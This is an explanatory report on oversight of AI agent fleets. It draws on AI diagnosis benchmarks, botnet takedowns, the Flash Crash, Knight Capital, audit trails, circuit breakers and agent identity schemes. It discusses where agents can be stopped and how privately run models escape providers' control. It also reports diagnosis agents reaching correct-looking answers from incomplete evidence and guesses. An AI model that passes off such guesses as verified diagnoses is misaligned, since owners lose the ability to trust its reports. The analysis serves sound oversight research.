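People who investigate cloud failures increasingly use AI. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 90 failures from eight public collections. Each method received measurements, logs or other records from the time of the failure and from a normal period before it, and a list of the system's parts. It had to name the part where the failure began. Choosing at random would have been right 5.5% of the time.

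| Method | Right first time, average on mid-tier models | Right first time, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| One question to a model, with the evidence supplied | 65% | 74% |
| A model that writes its own database queries | 73% | 84% |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 77% | 87% |
| Five published agents with partly fixed procedures | 16–53% | Not tested |
| Statistical and causal methods without a language model | 6–39% | Not applicable |

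The simplest set-ups did best. In one of the failures, an online shop's inventory service stopped receiving requests because of a faulty setting. It produced no errors because it had no requests to process, while the shopping-cart service, which depended on it, produced hundreds. Two of the statistical methods looked for measurements that had risen sharply, so they ranked the inventory service's fall in requests second to last among 373 measurements. A published agent followed a fixed procedure that did not include reading the logs, and wrongly identified the cart service as the cause. The simple set-ups found a line in the cart's log about refused connections to the inventory service, and correctly identified that service as the cause.

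Their answers were also cheap and fast. One combination was right in 86% of cases for about five cents per case, and another reached the same accuracy in 45 seconds per case. Stronger models were also more consistent. When Bi and colleagues ran each test three times, agents using a mid-tier model were inconsistent on about a third of the cases, solving them in some runs but not others. With Sol, that share fell to 7–8%. Bi and colleagues could not afford to test the most capable models from Anthropic and Google, which may do better still.

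A correct answer does not always come from a proper investigation. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused 754 failures in two test applications and listed the facts an investigator would need to confirm each cause. GPT-5, an older model, named the right part and type of fault in 68% of cases on each application. But nearly half of those correct answers were based on incomplete evidence (33.1% of all cases on one application and 29.4% on the other).

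The researchers examined 100 such investigations by GPT-5 and two other models. In 73, the agent saw a relevant error message and stopped without tracing it to its source. In another 22, the evidence fitted more than one explanation and the agent guessed. In only five had the agent confirmed the cause in a valid way that the researchers hadn't listed. Experienced engineers take such shortcuts too, and they often work when the same message always has the same cause. But an owner who plans to switch off an agent or rewrite its instructions needs to know whether the diagnosis was only a good guess. Changing the software around the model can help agents collect the evidence needed. With the same model, GLM-5.1, Codex collected complete evidence in more than 80% of cases on both applications, compared with 68% and 38% for a more basic agent.

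AI did much worse when there were few obvious clues. On one of the two applications, the hardest failures slowed services that still appeared healthy. GPT-5 found none of the causes, and the best of the eleven models found 29%. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 investigations in *Beyond Fault Localization* and found that accuracy fell as the chain from cause to symptom grew longer. Agents were also better at listing the affected services than at working out how the fault had spread between them. Some agents reached the faulty service but didn't look at its measurements, then blamed a service that was only showing the effects. Extra checks on how agents used their evidence raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, so at least some of these mistakes are avoidable.

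The tests cover fairly simple failures. Most of the faults were planted, and Bi and colleagues excluded cases that had several faults, left no sign of the cause in the records, or began when the system was already misbehaving. They would probably have excluded the AWS outage, in which a DNS error, expired leases and misleading health checks followed one another. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collected 950 reports of real incidents from five cloud systems, but it gave models only a short description of each incident and scored them on how closely their wording matched the engineers' explanation. A model can score well this way and still name the wrong cause, so it is hard to say how the results on planted faults would change in real outages.

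### What carries over to agents

The AWS outage involved no language models, but a fleet of AI agents could fail in the same way if they share files, retry failed work and act on information that may be out of date. Better-behaved models alone would not prevent such a failure. Even thorough testing of each agent separately would miss these problems, so an owner would need to test agents together, with some running slowly, and practise recovering after a shared service has been down for hours.

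Fixed interfaces make microservices easier to diagnose than agents. The median service at Meta accepts only one kind of request. When a call between services fails, it usually produces an error code or a refused connection, as in the inventory case. Agents exchange ordinary language, in which a false figure looks much like a true one. If Agent C misread its units, the logs would contain no error, and error rates and response times would stay normal.

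Agents may have an advantage because they can judge what they receive. An agent applying an old plan might notice that newer ones existed, while the Enactor's code had no instruction to check again. But counting on this would be unwise, because the agents in the AI Village readily believed in an invented contact list. The 65–87% accuracy on planted software faults is therefore probably optimistic for a fleet of agents, where faults may be harder to see and have more than one cause.

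Ownership is probably the biggest difference. AWS engineers could find the fault in 50 minutes because they had access to the Planner, the Enactors and their records. They could limit traffic, restart machines and turn off the health checks' automatic removals without asking another company. After the outage, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it fixed the flaw. If the three Enactors had belonged to three companies, each company could have examined its own logs and found a program working as designed, and no one would have had the authority to stop all three.

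## What do botnets show?

AWS could end its outage because it owned every program involved, but defenders against a botnet own almost none of the machines they want to stop. A botnet is a large group of devices, such as home routers, cameras and PCs, that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely. They use it to send spam, overwhelm websites or hide the source of other crimes. A botnet may contain hundreds of thousands of devices, each doing a few simple things, and their owners seldom know that anything is wrong.

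Botnets are a harsh test of oversight in an open environment because their operators hide. Most owners of AI agents would probably help investigate a problem, so botnets are a better guide to overseeing agents whose owners can't or won't cooperate than to overseeing an ordinary company's agents.

### How researchers watched Mirai

In late 2016, a botnet called Mirai knocked several well-known websites and services offline. Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), mostly without access to the infected devices. They monitored 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Infected devices contacted addresses at random, so many of their messages arrived there, and an oddity in Mirai's code gave each message a recognisable mark. The researchers recorded 116.2 billion messages with that mark, compared with about 86 expected by chance.

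Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and had infected about 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The number of infected devices initially doubled about every 75 minutes. It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September, peaked at about 600,000 in late November, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

Counting addresses would have overstated the number of devices. The marked messages came from 55.4 million addresses, more than 90 times the number of devices at the peak, because internet providers often give a customer a new address. The researchers instead counted how many devices were active at the start of each hour. Counting AI agents by their accounts or sessions could lead to a similar mistake.

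Because the devices ran copies of the same software, researchers could learn a lot about the rest by studying one copy. Akamai, an internet company that took part in the study, ran a program that posed as an infected device and collected 64,000 commands from Mirai's control servers. However, Mirai's author had published the code at the end of September 2016, and other criminals soon made their own versions. The researchers found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. They could then learn less about the other versions from a sample of one, as happens with AI agents that start as copies and then change in different ways.

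Mirai's authors gave themselves away through their activity online, not through the devices they infected. In January 2017 the journalist Brian Krebs, whose website Mirai had attacked, publicly identified the main author by connecting online aliases, forum posts and business disputes. Three men pleaded guilty in a US federal court that December. They later received probation, partly because they had helped the FBI with other cases.

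Catching Mirai's creators did not remove its code from circulation. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, a later study based on more than four years of measurements, still ranked Mirai's variants among the dominant malware on internet-connected household devices. Almost ten years after Mirai appeared, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) linked its variants to another botnet, Popa.

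### Infection in minutes, clean-up in years

Conficker, which began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, shows how long clean-up can take even after the operators have gone. By early 2009, a group of companies and researchers had taken control of most of the web addresses where infected machines looked for instructions. The machines then contacted the group's servers instead, giving the group a record of nearly the whole botnet.

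*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed more than five years of this record. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the defenders took over. After peaking, infections in the median country fell by 37% a year. At that rate they would halve every 18 months, about 10,000 times as long as Mirai initially took to double.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to tell internet providers about infected customers and help with the clean-up. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster in those countries. Differences between countries in technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained 78% of the variation in how widely Conficker had spread at its peak, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed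 copies often turn off automatic updates, so they miss fixes that would otherwise install without any effort from them.

Some providers may have ignored Conficker because its operators had abandoned it, but infected machines were still open to other attacks. About 15% of the addresses in GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records. The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared the two day by day. Finland, which had been notifying customers since 2005, had consistently low infection rates. This may show that a long effort reduces infections, although one country is weak evidence.

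### What internet providers can do

An internet provider can identify the customer behind an address, which an outside researcher usually can't. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) examined 138 million addresses that contacted a spam trap between 2005 and 2008. A spam trap is a domain that exists only to attract junk mail. Of at least 4,000 providers worldwide, ten accounted for about 30% of the addresses and 50 for more than half. Mirai's infections were also concentrated, with 44.3% in ten networks.

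This makes the problem look much more manageable, since 50 companies are few enough to bring together. But they also have to act. Van Eeten and colleagues found that providers of similar size could differ a hundredfold in their number of infected machines. Some of that gap may come from technical differences that hide infections, but the gap suggests that providers have a lot of freedom in how they respond. One provider with more than four million customers was contacting about 1,000 of them a month. If only 1% of its customers had infected machines, contacting each of them once would have taken more than three years.

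Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested a stronger response. When a European provider learned that a customer had a Mirai infection, it could cut the connection down to 41 approved websites and show a page explaining what to do. Customers could restore their own connection by filling in a form about how they had fixed the problem, though they lost this option after repeated infections. The researchers randomly assigned 123 customers to three groups:

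| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined the connection and sent an email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Sent only an email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Sent nothing for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Email made no detectable difference, and only half of the customers interviewed from the email group remembered receiving it. Quarantine raised the share of clean connections by 18 percentage points over doing nothing, but the groups were small, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 3 to 33 points.

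Restarting a device removed Mirai, which partly explains why so many infections disappeared without help. On the provider's business network, where customers may restart devices less often, only 58% became clean without a notice. Later versions that survive a restart would probably be harder to remove.

Only five of the 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the experiment showed signs of infection again over the next five months. But vulnerable devices in Çetin and colleagues' laboratory caught Mirai again within minutes, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

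Many customers solved the problem without understanding it. About a third of those in quarantine ran a virus scanner on a PC, which could not clean an infected camera, but many also unplugged a device. The provider could trace an infection to a household but not to a specific device, so it left the cleanup to the people who lived there.

A larger study by Çetin, Altena and colleagues covered 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers. But the provider relied on reports that covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see each day. Quarantine also costs money and annoys customers, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Of the 97 customers in the earlier group, 18 complained that they couldn't work and five threatened to cancel their contracts. Only a fraction of providers used quarantine, and Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may need to make providers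 partly liable for infections on their networks.

### Botnets with and without a centre

The largest recent botnets are bigger than Mirai was. Google said in a lawsuit in July 2025 that BadBox 2.0 had taken over more than ten million Android devices. Later that year, the internet company Cloudflare estimated that another botnet, Aisuru, controlled between one and four million devices. Some BadBox devices carried the malware before they were sold, so manufacturers and shops could have stopped those infections more easily than the owners could.

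Police usually look for a small number of servers or web addresses that a criminal operation depends on. In November 2026, the US Justice Department announced action against Gootloader, malicious software that criminals had used in ransomware attacks (*Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*). According to Phillips (2026), in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*, the authorities removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seized web addresses the criminals were using. The attacks had hit at least 44 victims in the United States.

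The infected machines in the Sality botnet communicated directly with one another, so there was no central server to seize. The botnet ran for 23 years before an international operation disrupted it on 31 August 2026. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike targeted the lists of other infected machines that held the network together, and used deception to make the network cut those machines off. The same method worked across the network because its machines followed the same rules, so the kind of shared weakness that causes correlated failures helped the defenders in this case.

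The operation cut off more than 15,000 infected computers, according to *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026). Some headlines give far higher totals. Kapko reports 11 million infected devices over Sality's lifetime, but *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives Europol's figures as 11 million addresses and up to one million machines at the peak. The operator no longer controls the computers, but they still need cleaning, so the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to find them. Officials have not named the operator.

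The takedown of Sality shows that a network can be vulnerable even without a central server. But CrowdStrike had to work out in detail how the software behaved, and called the operation its most complex botnet takedown. In a network of AI agents with many different designs, there might be no single method that works on all of them.

### Where someone could stop AI agents

AI agents may depend on a few companies even when they have millions of owners. If an agent uses a model over the internet, the model's provider can stop it by closing the account. Seizing a botnet's control server is less effective because the cameras it controlled stay infected, whereas an agent can't plan another step without its model. The provider can also correct a fault in the model for every customer at once.

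The table compares the main organisations that could intervene, and what happens to their power when someone runs the model on a private machine.

| Organisation | What it can observe | What it can stop | With a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its models | An account, or every agent on a model | Loses both |
| Cloud host | Who rents its computers and how heavily they use them | Programs on those computers | Loses both |
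| Payment service | Transfers through its own system | Those transfers | Keeps both |
| Internet provider | Which services a customer contacts | The customer's connection | Keeps both |

A company in one of these positions still has to recognise harmful behaviour. Mirai was easy to spot because its messages carried a distinctive mark and reached addresses that nobody had a legitimate reason to contact. Harmful behaviour by an AI agent that orders goods or edits documents would be harder to spot, because the agent uses the same services as everyone else.

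Closing accounts can also stop legitimate work, as quarantine did for some of the internet provider's customers. AI model providers have a similar reason to hesitate, since they would be cutting off paying customers. But they may have stronger reasons to act than internet providers do, because the harm involves their own product. An operator who can create fake identities in bulk may also open new accounts after a closure.

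Once someone downloads a model and runs it at home, its developer can't see what it does, correct it or withdraw it, just as Mirai's creators could not recall their code. The most capable models need expensive hardware, so many people who download them will still rent computers from a cloud host. But a narrow agent may need only a small model that runs on an ordinary PC. A world of many narrow agents could therefore offer fewer places to intervene than one that depends on a few very capable systems.

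Payment services and internet providers would still have some power over these private agents. A payment service could block an agent's suspicious transfer whatever model it used, though it couldn't block a cryptocurrency payment made outside its system or stop the agent from deleting files. An internet provider could disconnect a whole household, but would struggle to tell the agent's activity from a person's.

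Agents on private machines may also share a harness, and its developers could publish a fix that helps every owner who installs it. Automatic updates would reach far more owners than a notice would, but some would turn the updates off. Conficker infections kept rising for about two years after Microsoft released the fix that should have stopped them.

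## What does algorithmic trading show?

Financial markets fall between AWS, which owned every program in its outage, and a botnet, whose machines belong to strangers. In algorithmic trading, software decides when to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity. Each program has a narrow job, such as selling a pension fund's shares gradually or earning a small margin by always offering both to buy and to sell. The programs belong to competing firms that keep their methods secret, and they react to one another within thousandths of a second. But their orders reach the market through registered brokers, and regulators can demand records and punish offenders. Markets are therefore the closest existing case to what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, in which a large fleet of narrow agents has many owners but common rules.

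### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes, then regained most of the loss. The fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Investors were already worried about European debt, but no news that afternoon could explain such a sudden drop.

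The crash began in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. According to the regulators' account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 PM to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The program was designed to supply 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell.

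High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell extremely quickly and hold little for long, were among the first buyers. Soon they were selling too, often to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Total volume was therefore about 55,000 contracts. A program set to sell 9% of that would try to sell about 5,000, even though the high-frequency traders were keeping hardly any of what they bought. The fund's program used high volume as a signal that there were willing buyers, but its own selling led the high-frequency traders to trade more, which raised the volume.

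By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. After falling 5.1% in 13 minutes, it rose 6.4% in the next 23.

Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. The share price of Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 a minute later. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

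### The search for a cause

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees contracts like the E-mini. Their staff published preliminary findings after 12 days and a joint report on 1 October, nearly five months after the crash (SEC, 2010). In the report, they attributed the crash to the fund's large sale, made when traders were already nervous, and to how other programs reacted to it.

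Kirilenko and colleagues had records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on 3–6 May. They concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders were much more likely than ordinary market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before the price moved, which left slower traders with worse terms. After the first results came out, the CFTC closed academic access to the data, so outsiders could not easily check or extend the work.

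When the E-mini becomes cheap compared with the underlying shares, traders normally buy the contract and sell the shares, which brings in buyers from the larger share market. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* adds suggestive evidence that this trading between the two markets broke down, leaving the fund to sell to whoever was still buying in Chicago.

In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in London. Sarao had adapted a standard trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at once. The program kept moving these orders so that they stayed at least three or four price steps away from the best offer. Other traders could see the orders, but they were unlikely to result in a sale, and the program eventually cancelled nearly all of them. They were meant to make prices fall by faking a large supply, a practice known as spoofing.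 On 6 May 2010, the program ran for more than two hours before the crash, with close to $200 million of sell orders. The CFTC alleged that this contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every order in the E-mini to the thousandth of a second. They found an unusual build-up of sell orders far from the current price, consistent with spoofing. But orders that far away had almost no measurable effect on later prices, so they thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. They thought the fund's sale and the nervous market were enough to explain it. They also argued that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, nobody could have foreseen it.

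In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to the CFTC (2016), he also agreed to admit its allegations, including that he had manipulated the E-mini's price on the day of the crash. The Los Angeles Times still reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash (*Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention rather than jail, partly because he had helped the government identify other offenders.

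Aldrich and colleagues make the stronger case, because they tested whether orders like Sarao's move prices, while an admission in a settlement can't show what the market would have done without him. But they could not rule out that another firm's program stopped buying because it saw his distant orders. The records contained each program's orders but not the rules that produced them, and nobody could rerun the afternoon without Sarao's orders, so more detailed records of the same kind would not have settled the question.

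The courts could punish Sarao without settling what caused the crash, because US law forbids placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Rules for AI agents could similarly ban conduct that an investigator can find in one agent's records. Such rules would do nothing about a program like the fund's, which broke no rule of this kind.

### One missed server at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, made a software error that cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years.

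Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012, Knight's engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the marker that had once switched it on. A technician then missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and no second person checked the work.

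When the market opened on 1 August, the reused marker triggered Power Peg on the eighth server. Without the counting, Power Peg kept sending orders long after the customers' orders were complete. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight had warnings an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 AM, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not show the limit, and the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. While looking for the fault,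 engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). One missing safeguard was a simple check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This would have revealed the problem almost immediately, without anyone having to understand Power Peg. Testing one of the seven updated servers would not have exposed the problem, because the eighth only appeared to be a copy of it.

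People could disagree about which of Knight's mistakes was decisive. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003 or retested it properly in 2005, the technician's slip would probably have done little harm, so a rule that picks the earliest decisive error would not pick that slip. Knight could correct all of these mistakes anyway, because it owned the servers and the code. Even a perfect account of the Flash Crash would not have given any single firm the power to prevent another. The fund could sell more carefully, but it couldn't change how its competitors' programs responded to the next large sale.

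Knight owned everything involved but was still slow to find the cause, and it lost about $10 million for every minute its staff spent looking. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the losses before anyone knew what was wrong.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Before 2010, US regulators had to combine records from many exchanges and brokers to follow trading across markets, which was slow and prone to error. Twenty days after the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed a single system for all these records, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the CAT works and what it costs.

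The CAT covers shares and options. Brokers and exchanges report each time they receive, create, send on, change or cancel an order, or complete a trade. Cancellations matter because spoofing consists largely of orders that never become trades. An older system that regulators still use records only completed trades, so it can't show spoofing.

The CAT can link firms' records without the firms seeing one another's records. Suppose an investor places an order with Broker A, which passes it to Broker B, which sends it to an exchange. Each firm reports the order under its own identifier, along with the details of the handover. A central database matches A's report of sending the order with B's report of receiving it, then B's report of sending it with the exchange's report of receiving it. The database then gives the chain a single identifier. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain". Meta's services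 pass one identifier along while they work, but the CAT can link the records afterwards, which suits competitors that don't want to share a system.

The exchanges expected the CAT to take in about 58 billion records a day, but it took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 610 billion per trading day. The SEC estimated in 2016 that running it would cost $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget was over $248 million. Later savings helped reduce the 2026 budget to about $156 million. At 2024 volumes, the 2026 budget comes to about a dollar per million events, excluding what firms spend preparing their reports. Having a small language model read each event at *StepShield*'s price would cost $300 per million, or about $46 billion a year. Storing records may also be much cheaper than reviewing them for a fleet of agents.

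The system took a long time to build, even though the law required it. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported the CAT complete in July 2024. The CAT still wouldn't include the E-mini trades that began the Flash Crash, because it covers only shares and options and the E-mini is a futures contract. An investigator following the selling from the Chicago futures market into the share market would have to combine separate records.

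Privacy objections have changed what the CAT holds. The original plan included customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. The SEC dropped the most sensitive items in 2020 and most of the rest in 2025, and in January 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data already collected. The CAT still gives each customer a code, so a regulator can follow one customer's trades across brokers but must ask a broker for the name. This arrangement could suit AI agents whose principals want privacy, provided that somebody reliable keeps the names. Opponents have also challenged in court the SEC's authority to require the system.

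The exchanges and brokers have also fought over who pays. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange and the brokers on the two sides. Opponents challenged the new model in court in March 2026. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, also objected to the system's governance, pointing out that four groups of exchanges controlled 21 of the 27 votes and so could impose costs on everyone else.

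In November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the CAT. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC would replace 29 exchanges and associations as the system's owner and operator, using money from Congress. Firms would keep reporting much the same data. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, supports the proposal, and the SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027. So 16 years after the crash, the system works, but its members still haven't agreed on who should run it or pay for it.

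### Marking the algorithm

The European Union's MiFID II rules, which took effect in January 2018, also require firms to record which algorithm or person made an investment decision and which one carried it out. The firm gives each algorithm a unique code and must keep using it. If a faulty program sends orders in fifty different shares, an exchange can find them all with one search for its code. Searching by the firm's name would also return orders from every other program the firm runs.

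The code doesn't reveal how the algorithm works, so it could not have shown whether any program reacted to Sarao's orders. It can also hide differences between copies. Knight's eight servers would probably have shared one code, because Knight believed they were running the same software. Designers of logs for AI agents would face the same problem when two copies of an agent had different prompts or memories.

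### Circuit breakers

The five-second pause in the E-mini came from a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that slows or halts activity when a measurement crosses a set limit. Regulators also use circuit breakers for whole markets. During most of the trading day, US share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses like the one in 2010. A pause removes the advantage of selling first and gives buyers time to return before trading restarts in an orderly way. The E-mini's recovery after the pause seems to support them. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that, at about the same time, reports of trades in a large share fund began to be labelled as late. The reports had been arriving later and later since the crash began, and the labels appeared once the delay reached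 90 seconds. The recovery started immediately afterwards, so traders may have come back because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary, and the pause may also have been necessary, but a single episode isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

A circuit breaker can also hasten selling. In 1994, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a mathematical model that traders who expect a halt may sell early, while they still can, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. On 4 January 2016, China introduced market-wide circuit breakers that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

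US markets hit their 7% limit on four days in March 2020 but did not reach 13% on any of them. The wider gap between the limits may have helped, since traders in China knew after the first halt that a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day. But the two countries' markets differ in many other ways, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts. On this evidence, brief pauses are a sensible precaution, but a long closure that traders expect is risky.

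Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for economies of AI agents that would automatically halt activity when some measure of risk passes a limit. Choosing the measure is the hard part. A count of transactions would be easy to collect, but transactions surged in the Flash Crash while real buyers were disappearing. And if the number of agents more than doubles each year, as IDC expects, a limit set at twice today's normal activity would trip within a year even if nothing went wrong. Errors and cancelled jobs might be better signs of trouble, although Agent C's misread figures would have produced neither.

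The magnet effect could be stronger among agents that watch the measure constantly. Suppose a bank froze withdrawals once 50,000 clients had asked for their money in one day. An agent that saw the count reach 45,000 would have a strong incentive to withdraw its client's deposit immediately, and so would all its copies. Keeping the limit secret or varying it at random would weaken this incentive but make it harder for honest users to plan.

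A halt also works only where someone can impose it. All E-mini orders pass through one exchange, which can stop matching them, but the pause didn't protect shares trading elsewhere. Similarly, a platform could halt the agents that meet on it, but agents in an open environment could carry on somewhere else. A market pause also leaves traders' holdings unchanged, whereas an agent paused partway through a task may leave a database half changed or a patient's appointment unconfirmed.

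### What markets have that agent fleets lack

A trading firm must be a registered broker or go through one to connect to a US exchange, so it can't connect anonymously. Since 2011 the SEC has required these brokers to block erroneous orders and limit each customer's total exposure. The rule did not prevent Knight's loss, but it gave the SEC a firm to hold responsible. Most AI agents don't have to act through a firm with similar duties.

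Orders also follow a standard format. An order to sell 500 Accenture shares at $40 has separate fields for the share, the quantity and the price, so a computer can add up a thousand orders or compare the orders entering a system with those leaving it. That is why a simple check could have saved Knight. When agents pass work along in ordinary language, a checker has much less to add up, and two agents may describe the same job in different words.

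Above all, a market has a price that everyone can see. When Accenture's shares fell to one cent, it was obvious that something was wrong. The exchanges also used prices to undo some of the damage, by cancelling trades made at least 60% away from the earlier price. Prices reveal a crash within seconds, but they are a poor guide to slower harms, such as pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high. If a fleet of agents gave a million people slightly bad financial advice, no number would suddenly drop, and many of those people would have acted on the advice before anyone noticed.

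## What would agent identities and logs make possible?

When US regulators trace a suspicious share order, they can ask the broker for the customer's name, but someone who traces a harm to an AI agent may have nobody to ask. Suppose the bank works out that Agent C misread the units in the financial report, but Agent C was a document reader that Agent A found on the public internet. The bank has only a web address that no longer responds and a name that anyone could have chosen, so it can't get the fault corrected or recover the client's loss.

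The same gap exists inside companies. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys (passwords for programs). Records kept by organisations that share keys may not show which agent acted.

An agent identifier is a lasting name that others can verify and trace to the agent's principal. If logs used the same name, an investigator could trace a harm to an agent, and then to someone accountable for that agent.

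### From labels to proof

Alan Chan and colleagues set out much of the agenda in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which proposed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In *IDs for AI Systems* later that year, they suggested identifying each running instance, such as a single session with a chatbot, and attaching information that others could look up before dealing with it. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also proposed shared systems for shaping how agents interact and for detecting and remedying harm.

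Later designs focus on proof, because a label is easy to copy. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending the standards behind "Log in with Google" buttons so that a user could give an agent limited authority and take it back. Some designs from 2026 also check which model and instructions the agent is using.

An agent's name can refer to different things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent, the running copy and the authority that a principal has delegated. Ten thousand copies of the bank's document checker share a model and a configuration, but they may work for different clients. An investigator looking for a design flaw needs to know the model and configuration, but to find the person responsible, they need to know whose authority the copy was using.

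### From issue to revocation

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system for agents that work across organisations. Suppose the bank and the data company that owns Agent C both use it.

Each agent gets a pair of linked keys. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. The agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, a short fingerprint calculated from the key. An impostor can copy the identifier but can't sign messages as that agent without the private key.

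The next step links the agent to its principal. Each organisation runs a certificate authority, a program that issues certificates to that organisation's agents. Agent A's certificate lists its identifier, its role, the bank's name, the issuer and the expiry date. The bank and the data company exchange their authorities' public keys in advance and need to share nothing else. Each authority can certify only its own organisation's agents, so an intruder at the data company can't create false bank agents.

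Agent A may then need to pass some of its authority to Agent C. If the bank lets Agent A read 200 client files and spend $500 on data before six o'clock, Agent A could let Agent C read one file before five o'clock and spend nothing. Otsuka and colleagues' rule for such chains is that each handover may narrow the permissions but never widen them. Each agent signs the permission it passes on, so whoever receives a request at the end of the chain can follow the signatures back to the bank.

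Existing standards handle one handover well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a longer chain. Nguyen and Husain simulated a single checkpoint that had access to the origin of every request, rather than building signed permissions. Two separate companies would not have such a checkpoint.

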